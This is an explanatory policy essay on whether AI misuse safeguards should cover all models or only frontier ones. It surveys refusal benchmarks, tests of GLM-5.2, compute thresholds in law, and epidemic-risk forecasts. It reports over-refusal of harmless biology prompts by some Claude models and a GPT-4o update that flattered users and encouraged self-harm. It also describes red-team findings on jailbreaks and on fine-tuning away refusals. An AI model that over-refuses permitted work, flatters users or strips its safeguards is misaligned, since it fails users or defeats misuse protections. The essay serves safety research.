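# Should AI safeguards cover every model or only the most capable ones?

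## Safeguards, frontier models and the meaning of coverage

AI safeguards are measures that make an AI model harder to misuse. Developers add them to general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because abilities that help a virologist or a network engineer can also help someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a computer. Some models refuse dangerous requests, run behind filters and are available only to known customers, but many others have weak protection or none, and anyone can download them.

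Most organised effort has gone into frontier models, the most capable at a given time. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage risk as their models improve. There is much less agreement on how far below the frontier safeguards should extend.

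### Kinds of safeguard

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Some safeguards change the weights. Others are part of the service around the model and work only while the developer controls who can access the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) uses the industry's terms for these two kinds, model-level and system-level.

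Model-level protection can begin before training. Developers use classifiers and keyword searches to find and remove dangerous text from the training data, such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens, so that the model never learns it. It is hard to remove this text without also losing biology that supports vaccine research, and a model can sometimes infer what the filter removed.

In refusal training, which comes later, developers show the model examples of dangerous requests paired with polite refusals, or they ask people to rate its answers and train it towards the highly rated ones. They may also include known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals, so that the model learns to resist them. Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. Another technique, unlearning, is meant to delete dangerous knowledge after training,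 but modest retraining can often bring it back.

System-level protection starts with filters, which are separate programs that check each request and reply and block the dangerous ones. Developers can also monitor a user's whole history, since someone can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. If they spot such a user, they can close the account. They can also check identities, release a new model to a small group before the public, or withdraw a model altogether. All these measures require users to access the model through the developer, or a company hosting it for the developer, without getting the weights themselves.

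The November 2025 update to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* reported that in tests, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers therefore combine several imperfect safeguards and hope that they have different weaknesses. Defences outside the AI system, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, work the same way whichever model a person used, so they don't raise the question of which models to cover.

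### Open and closed weights

Users can reach a closed-weight model only through a service its developer controls, such as an app or an API (which lets other software send requests to the model). Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe several levels of access in between. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them (retrain them a little on their own data), but what matters for safeguards is whether users can download the model.

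| Safeguard | Where it sits | After anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Weights | Stays, unless someone teaches the model what it missed |
| Refusal training | Weights | Stays until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Input and output filters | Service | The user can switch them off |
| Monitoring and account bans | Service | The developer sees no requests and has no account to close |
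| Identity checks, staged access | Service | No effect on anyone who has a copy |
| Updates and withdrawal | Service | Users can ignore the update and keep the old copy |

Two OpenAI releases illustrate the last row. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Four months later it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's downloads from Hugging Face, the main hosting site, at over three million a month, and points out that OpenAI had no equivalent way to withdraw it. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which will stop many casual users, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

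The same authors note that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. A misuser may therefore only need to find one of these, without knowing how to fine-tune a model. Casper and colleagues argue that people can undo the safeguards of any model whose weights they hold if they retrain it enough, so the realistic aim for a released model is to make that retraining long and expensive.

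Open release also has large benefits. Researchers can test a model independently, people with little money can adapt it to their own language or trade, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data anywhere. Someone could also steal closed weights, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case by December 2025.

### Coverage and strength

Coverage is the set of models that safeguards apply to, and strength is how well each of those models resists misuse. People who call for "more safety" often don't distinguish between them, but a policy can have broad coverage and little strength, or the reverse.

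Suppose that ten models could help with a certain crime. In one case, the best model has filters that stop 99 of every 100 attempts, and the other nine have no protection. In the other, all ten models refuse half of all attempts. If someone makes ten independent attempts, the chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, against the strong filters and 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, against the weak refusals. Strong but narrow protection mostly keeps the misuser from using the best model, but it leaves the second best unprotected. Weak but wide protection deters few people other than those who give up after one failed attempt.

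If attempts were independent, the test result above, success half the time within ten attempts, would mean roughly a 7% chance on each. This is only a rough guide, because real attackers learn from failure and developers ban people who keep failing.

Safeguards can also differ in strength between two versions of one model. Anthropic offers the same weights under two names (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has additional biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 lacks those additional safeguards, and outside one security product Anthropic offers it only through programmes for trusted users. Both versions count as covered, but protection against misuse of Mythos depends far more on who is given access.

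Universal coverage means safeguards on every model that could add to the harm in question, so a program that tidies up meeting notes needs no defence against bioweapons requests. Frontier-only coverage means safeguards on only the most capable models, a definition that can be read in more than one way.

### Two meanings of "frontier-only"

"The most capable models" can mean the top few at any given time, so that older models drop out as new ones arrive. It can also mean every model above a fixed level of capability. Models above that level stay covered permanently, so the group keeps growing.

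Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed a fixed threshold and a moving one, using the amount of computation in training (measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP) as a rough proxy for capability. For a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, their median forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306 for 2028. That is about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028. For a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest so far, the median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator with a fixed staff would find the moving threshold much easier to manage.

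A rule that covered only the five most capable models would have stopped covering OpenAI's GPT-5 little more than four months after its release. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scored 150.0 on an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. It led the index for its first 61 days, but by 17 December at least five newer models had scored higher. By June 2026 the highest score was 161.3, and more than 20 models ranked above GPT-5, including the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2.

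GPT-5 was as capable in June as it had been in August. A fixed line at 150 would have covered it throughout, along with the 20 or so others as they appeared. In practice, such a line would need some margin, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5 runs from 147 to 156 and many of the models near it are too close to rank. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so any leading model is likely to fall well outside a narrow moving line within a year.

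Where to draw the line depends on where one thinks the danger comes from. If the worry is mainly about new abilities that nobody has yet tested or prepared for, it makes sense for the line to move as the most capable models improve. If the worry is about a specific kind of help, such as working instructions for a known pathogen, an old model that can provide it is no safer because a better model exists. Only better defences outside the model could reduce that danger, and they would have to arrive as fast as the line moves.

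A fixed threshold in training FLOP is also a poor proxy for a fixed threshold in capability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the 10²⁵ threshold, and that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵, though the GPT-5 figure is much more speculative. If these estimates are roughly right, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed about a seventh as much compute. As training gets more efficient, a capability threshold will cover models that a compute threshold misses.

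### The models left outside

Four groups can fall outside frontier-only coverage, and they do so for different reasons.

If the capability threshold for safeguards rises as new models are released, older closed models eventually fall below it. They are the easiest group to deal with, because the developer still controls them and can either leave the filters running or end the service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists a retirement date of 30 November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, fourteen months after its release, and requests to a retired model fail. However, cloud companies that host the same models may set their own retirement dates, and Anthropic hopes to make its past models available again one day.

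Small models are cheap and fast, and developers have often given them lighter safeguards because they could do less. That reason weakens as small models become more capable. In October 2025, Anthropic judged that its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 posed only limited risks of helping with weapons and released it under a less restrictive standard than its larger models, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*. Haiku 5.5 followed a year later. Anthropic describes it as "not at the frontier" but treats it as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it runs the model behind automated filters. Anthropic is applying a fixed capability threshold here, and a threshold that moved with the frontier would have missed the model. The company also uses more than one threshold, keeping a broader set of biology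 restrictions for stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

Open-weight models can fall above or below a capability threshold for safeguards. They have recently trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI, but some come closer. R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, scored within about three points of OpenAI's o1, which then led Epoch AI's index. Covering such a model does not achieve much by itself, because its developer can test it, filter its training data and train it to refuse, but cannot make anyone who downloads it keep the system-level safeguards.

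Specialised scientific models are easy to overlook because they may do badly, or nothing at all, on general tests. A tool that designs proteins cannot hold a conversation, so a ranking of chatbots will not include it, even if it could help someone with a laboratory do harm. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's summary of the findings of Bengio, Clare and colleagues, reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in a survey had any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open-source. The Frontier Model Forum describes access controls as widely used for biological tools, but the survey figure deserves more weight because it rests on a count. The Forum itself regards filters and monitoring as only theoretical for these tools.

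If only frontier models have safeguards, someone refused by the best model can use the best unprotected one instead. How much of the protection of universal coverage does frontier-only coverage then provide?

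## Which models are protected today, in practice and in law

A small number of closed models have strong safeguards today, and many leading open-weight models fall below the thresholds in the main laws on AI risk. But some closed models refuse very little, and a few open-weight models refuse more than half of the dangerous requests in tests. The best measurements are in biology, where one group has asked dozens of models the same questions.

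### Refusals of dangerous biology requests

SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit, built a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) to measure how often models refuse dangerous biology requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, ran it on 52 models from 10 developers between April and July 2026. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote all 542 prompts by hand, and every prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. There are three sets:

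- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on the most dangerous material, such as how to obtain a live high-risk pathogen or get past the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio wants models to refuse these for everyone except vetted people who test the safeguards.
- Biomedical Dual-Use has 149 prompts on legitimate research that someone could exploit, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Models should refuse the public but answer verified scientists.
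- Related Biology has 144 harmless prompts, many of them deliberately close to the line. Models should always answer.

Each model received every prompt ten times, with no follow-up messages. If the developer's filter blocked the request, that counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models voted on whether the reply contained the specific thing the user had asked for. An answer with a warning still counted as an answer, while vague background information counted as a refusal.

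The table shows, for some of the models, the share of the 398 dangerous prompts (the first two sets combined) that each refused. SecureBio retested four of these models on 2 July.

| Model | Weights | First run | 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.4% | |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
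| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 46.9% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 41.1% | |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | |

Every open-weight model in the study refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. But open weights explain only part of the difference in refusal rates, since Google's Gemini 2.5 models are closed and refused only about 9% to 12%. Protection also varies a lot within one company. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41%, although Epoch AI gives them almost the same score for general ability (143.4 and 143.1). Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under its lighter standard, and the model may well know less virology than Opus 4. But someone refused by Opus 4 could have tried Haiku 4.5 and got an answer more often than not.

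Protection can change quickly, as the re-runs show. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points within weeks because Google put a filter in front of the model. None of its refusals came from the filter in the first run, but almost all of them did by July. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12. A company can strengthen or weaken a closed model's protection overnight, but it can't change downloaded copies of DeepSeek-V3.1.

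A model can refuse more prompts without becoming much less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer rate on harmless prompts fell by no more than about two percentage points after the change. Most models answered more than 98% of these prompts, but the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered only 76.3% and 78.7%. They mostly erred on borderline prompts, which suggests that Anthropic drew the line too cautiously rather than simply blocking biology.

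Marshall and colleagues also looked at what someone could get by trying several models. They counted a prompt as answered if a model refused it no more than six times out of ten. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388, and every model refused the other ten. Even without the open-weight models, the four closed models in the July re-run together answered around 60% of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 contributed none of those answers. The other three models come from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so safeguard coverage was uneven even at the frontier.

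SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that the best safeguards offer little practical security while highly capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This conclusion depends on whether the permissive models are capable enough to help with a weapon, which a refusal test cannot measure.

The best refusal training for open-weight models has probably improved since the summer. Reflection, an American developer, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for 13 open-weight models on the prompts used in SecureBio's test. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. These figures are not directly comparable with SecureBio's because Reflection used different graders. One of its three graders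 was gpt-oss-120b, which helped to grade its own answers and scored 14 points higher than in SecureBio's test. GLM-5.2, another grader, rose by 2.5 points at most, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct for the difference. The evidence for improvement is that Muse Glimmer and Beam both refused more often than gpt-oss-120b under the same graders.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

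A model that answers a dangerous question may answer it wrongly. BioTIER records only whether the reply contained what the user asked for, and Marshall and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on access to information. DeepSeek-V3.1's 5.6% therefore shows that it had almost no refusal policy for these topics, but not how much a novice could do with its answers.

The benchmark also leaves out jailbreaks, long conversations and languages other than English, all of which could make a high-scoring model easier to misuse than it looks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work on almost any topic) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's new filter may have stopped most people who simply asked, but done much less to stop someone who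 had one of these jailbreaks.

Even the strictest models had a gap. Of the prompts that the top four Claude models answered but should have refused, 42% to 45% belonged to a single theme, which SecureBio keeps secret for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. If developers copy each other's safeguards or work from the same list of dangerous topics, extending safeguards to more models will leave the same gap in each one.

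Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in how well they are protected. GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b each refused about 47% of the dangerous prompts, but OpenAI can also monitor GPT-5 mini's users, and the figure for gpt-oss-120b applies only to an unmodified copy. BioTIER's scores don't count monitoring or account bans, so they probably understate how much better protected the closed models are.

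### GLM-5.2 under closer testing

Tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, show how much a measurement of safeguards depends on the questions asked. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, as a misuser with enough hardware could. It tested the American models' safeguards with the companies' filters switched on, as they are for the public.

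GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all plainly malicious. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and picked the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten practical tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model is given a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and has to build a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones.

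The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

GLM-5.2 seems to react to stated intent, which would explain why the cyber results differ. CAISI's 30 requests announced a malicious purpose, whereas a task like those in ExploitBench looks the same whether a criminal or a security team sets it. Defenders also build exploits to find out which flaws matter most, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them. But refusals that depend on stated intent stop only people who reveal it, and criminals have no reason to do so.

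The biology results are harder to reconcile, because BioTIER recorded refusals on a third of dangerous prompts and SaferAI recorded none on its tasks. SaferAI used different tasks, about dual-use biology, where a request can look like ordinary research. The disagreement has limited practical importance for GLM-5.2, because all these tests used only prompts. CAISI points out that users who run the model themselves can remove its refusals, and treats its own test results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model.

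GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model only briefly, as CAISI has since found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is better at developing exploits. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed releasing the next version's weights because of cybersecurity risk. Whether any law required a framework depends mainly on how much computation went into the model.

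### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

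The 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its benchmark results, size or number of users, and it can change the threshold itself. In principle, the EU can therefore cover any general-purpose model it considers dangerous enough.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the compute used for later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about each new one and report critical safety incidents. Developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments.

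New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The White House has a voluntary review of new frontier models, which The Next Web describes as a check of certain closed models for cyber risk. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that American open-weight models were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. If so, the review leaves out the models whose developers have the most reason to find problems before release, because they cannot withdraw a model afterwards.

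None of these rules lists requests that a model must refuse. The EU requires developers to reduce systemic risks, while the two state laws mainly require them to describe their safety practices and follow them. A model covered by all of these rules can therefore still answer many dangerous questions.

The revenue test can also exclude companies that are large by other measures. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at about $65 billion. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, it will pass $500 million in 2028. Until then, Z.ai would be exempt from the heavier state duties however much computation it used.

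### Which models are above the lines

The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the legal thresholds. Epoch AI labels its entries "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". The last column shows Epoch AI's index of general ability.

| Model | Weights | Training FLOP | Label | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California, New York) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Yes | Yes | 147.4 |
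| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | Yes | No | 150.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | Yes | No | 121.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | No | No | 148.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | No | No | 140.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely | No | No | 144.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | No | No | 146.5 |

Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. The EU's presumption would cover GPT-4, a 2023 model, but not Kimi K2.5, which scores 26 points higher. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, but if the compute estimate is right, it was not a "frontier model" under California's definition.

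Some of these results could easily change. GPT-5 would cross the California threshold if Epoch AI's figure were too low by a factor of 1.5. Kimi K2.5 would cross the EU threshold if its figure were too low by a factor of 1.7, and DeepSeek-V3.2 would cross it at a factor of 2.4.

Epoch AI lists some later open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, without a compute figure. A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate by multiplying the model's active parameters, which are the ones it uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), by the number of training tokens, and then by six. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5. With 40 billion active parameters, the estimate is about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For Beam, with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, it is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

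Beam's compute figure leaves out later training, which included more than 100 million practice attempts at tasks. If each attempt used 100,000 tokens, which is only a guess, generating and learning from them would add about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Beam's total would still be roughly half of the EU's threshold. Reflection nevertheless describes Beam as competitive with larger models such as GLM-5.2.

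### The case for and against compute thresholds

A compute threshold is simple, and a developer knows early whether it will apply, because companies plan how much compute to use before training begins. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, and the tests also need the developer's help. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, because refusals would otherwise have hidden some of their ability. SaferAI had no version of Claude Opus 4.7 without those safeguards and could not complete its test.

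Thresholds also spare small developers. A company that can pay for a very large training run can usually also afford to write a safety framework and employ people to test the model. A university lab that adapts a small model for a local language falls below the threshold, so the law does not apply to it.

Outsiders may find the number hard to check, though. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and it gives no figure for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. This matters less for a law than for a research estimate, because a regulator can require the company to hand over its records.

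More efficient training is a more serious problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scores almost 25 points higher. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, and the Commission has the power to do so. A threshold of 4 × 10²⁴ would cover all four open-weight models in the table. But it would cover many models that pose little danger, in addition to the 165 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and developers would keep building more capable models with less compute.

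The EU's power to designate individual models is a better answer because it lets officials act on what a model can do. But if the Commission designates an open-weight model three months after release, people will already have copies. To prevent this, the Commission would have to designate the model before release, which requires the developer to share test results early.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates another gap. The new model benefits from the computation that went into the stronger one without repeating it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature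 passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distilled models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Enforcing such a rule would require proof of where the training data came from, which the GLM-5.2 case suggests is hard to get.

A developer can also improve a model after the main training run. Reflection found that Beam kept improving as more computation went into this later training, with no sign of a plateau. California's law partly addresses this by counting the computation used for fine-tuning toward its threshold, but if the original model is far below the threshold, the new version will probably be below it too.

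Finally, users can get more out of a model by using more computation when they run it. In one of Reflection's tests, models tried to disguise DNA sequences so that screening software would not recognise them. Beam averaged 27.9% per attempt, but 51.6% when only the best of three attempts counted. A misuser would still need some way to tell which attempt was best. Training compute does not measure this gain, and developers of open-weight models cannot see how many attempts a user makes. A threshold could account for the gain only by leaving a margin or by relying on tests that give the model many attempts.

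These objections matter most for known dangers. For those, regulators need to know what each model can do, and compute can at most help them decide which developers must run the tests. The largest training runs are still a sensible place to look for early warning of new abilities, and a compute threshold identifies those runs easily.

Thresholds can also differ by type of model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report general models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU, California and New York laws have no lower threshold for biology, so most specialised biological tools fall far below the thresholds they do set.

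## The argument that protecting the top models is enough

It makes sense for laws to cover only the largest training runs, and for companies to put strong safeguards only on their best models, if four things are true:

1. The worst harms need a highly capable model.
2. Few models are that capable.
3. Developers can protect those few.
4. People whom the protected models refuse gain little from weaker ones.

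Most of the benefit of protecting every model would then come from protecting the few most capable ones. Everyone could keep downloading and adapting the rest without filters or identity checks, and the public would lose little safety.

### The four premises

The idea that severe harm requires a highly capable model is most plausible when the harm involves something nobody has done before. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an article on the private fears of AI leaders, describes frontier models as much more likely than open ones to have the computing power to create something novel. For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) interviewed biology and biosecurity experts. Many thought a lone individual was unlikely to discover a new pandemic virus, since even professional research groups struggle to. A model that enabled one person to do so would have to be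 very capable.

But an attacker can copy published work instead of inventing something new. Stewart points out in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that the smallpox genome is freely available online and that scientists recreated the closely related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA in 2017. A model well short of the best in the world may be good enough to help someone repeat such work. Fraud and image abuse probably require even less capable models.

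The second premise requires that few models can give the particular help that makes a harm possible. It isn't enough that only a few models can be near the top at any one time. More models can give that help as other developers catch up, and open-weight models have recently been only about four months behind. The premise may therefore hold for only a few months after each new ability appears.

Developers of closed models can add safeguards to them, but it is less clear how well these stop people who persist. In a 2026 study, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, gave non-experts biosecurity tasks to do on a computer. Some had science backgrounds and knew how to program, while others came from the humanities. One group could only search the internet, and the other could also use several frontier models. The group with the models consistently did better, and on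 several benchmarks it beat trained experts. The models' refusals didn't appear to keep people from most of the relevant information.

The claim that users refused by the top models gain little from weaker ones has two problems. The best unprotected model may be nearly as useful for causing a given harm as the best protected one, and the people who bother to switch are probably the most determined. BISI judges that safeguards on frontier models alone are unlikely to deal with the risks from open-source biological tools already in circulation.

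This last claim follows from the first two if a model without the rare ability that a harm requires can't help at all, and every unprotected model lacks that ability. But if help comes by degrees, a somewhat worse model gives somewhat less help, and the argument depends on how much less.

### A simple model of the benefit

Three quantities are enough to make this precise. The model below is only an illustration, and it leaves out a great deal.

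- F is the added risk if the most capable models have no protection.
- G is the added risk from the best unprotected model, if everyone who wants to cause the harm has to use that one.
- s is the share of refused misusers who switch to it.

Suppose for now that safeguards work perfectly. If no model has any, misusers take the best model and the added risk is F. Universal coverage brings the added risk to zero, so it is worth F. Under frontier-only coverage a share s of the misusers move to the best unprotected model, and the added risk is s × G. Frontier-only coverage is therefore worth F − sG. As a share of the benefit of universal coverage, that is

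1 − sG/F

The share depends on the ratio of G to F and on how many people switch, not on the size of F alone. Two people who disagree by a factor of ten about the danger of AI-assisted epidemics can therefore still agree about the share, as long as their estimates of G differ by the same factor. The size of F matters when deciding whether the remaining risk is worth removing.

s is best thought of as a share of the danger rather than of the people. If nine of ten refused users give up but the tenth is the only one with a laboratory, s is close to 1.

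### Expert forecasts of epidemic risk

A published estimate can replace F for one harm, a large epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to TIME, the survey ran between December 2024 and February 2025.

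The participants then repeated the forecast on various assumptions about AI. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on frontier models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

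The virology assumption came true almost at once. By April 2025, SecureBio, which helped with the study, had found that OpenAI's o3 could match the virologists. Most participants had not expected that until after 2030. This doesn't mean the yearly risk is now 1.5%, because participants who thought the ability was years away may have pictured it arriving with many others. They might give a lower figure now that they can see a model pass the test while novices still fail in the laboratory.

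The influenza assumption is more useful for the model because it concerns what people can do with AI. Subtracting 0.3% from 1.25% gives an F of 0.95 percentage points. If anything, this estimate is slightly too low, because the 0.3% already allows for some chance of dangerous AI progress by 2028.

The protective measures came as a package. Frontier models had to have closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, and major economies had to make companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material check their customers and orders. Together these measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 points, or about nine tenths. The experts also forecast a milder scenario, in which AI enables 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and the package also brought that risk back close to the baseline.

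The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only the combined effect of the two measures, which could be divided between them in very different ways. If they work independently, the shares of added risk that each one lets through must multiply to about 0.1/0.95, or 10.5%. The model-side measure would then need to stop only 47% of the remaining risk if screening stopped 80% of the added risk, but 87% if screening stopped 20%.

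The study also can't show how much protecting weaker models would reduce the risk, because its model-side measure refers only to frontier models. A forecaster who took "frontier" to mean the best five models would have assumed that many capable open models were still in circulation. On that reading, the remaining 0.1 points include everything the weaker models add once DNA companies screen their orders, which would support frontier-only coverage. Another forecaster might have taken "frontier" to include any model that could teach a novice to make influenza. For this harm, that amounts to universal coverage, so the 0.4% would have no bearing on what happens when weaker models stay unprotected. To separate the effects of the two kinds of coverage, a survey would have to ask for one forecast with only the top models protected and another with all models protected, keeping DNA screening the same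 in both.

### The 2026 follow-up and a second estimate

TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the same experts again. Its 2026 follow-up is about a different question, how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from the summer of 2025, some of which lacked biosecurity safeguards.

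The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. When 65 of the forecasters answered again three months later, 26 had lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. So F was probably small for mid-2025 models, although current models are far more capable.

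The same forecasters also considered hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The second estimate is close to the 1.25% in the 2025 study, even though completing these tasks is easier than making influenza virus from start to finish.

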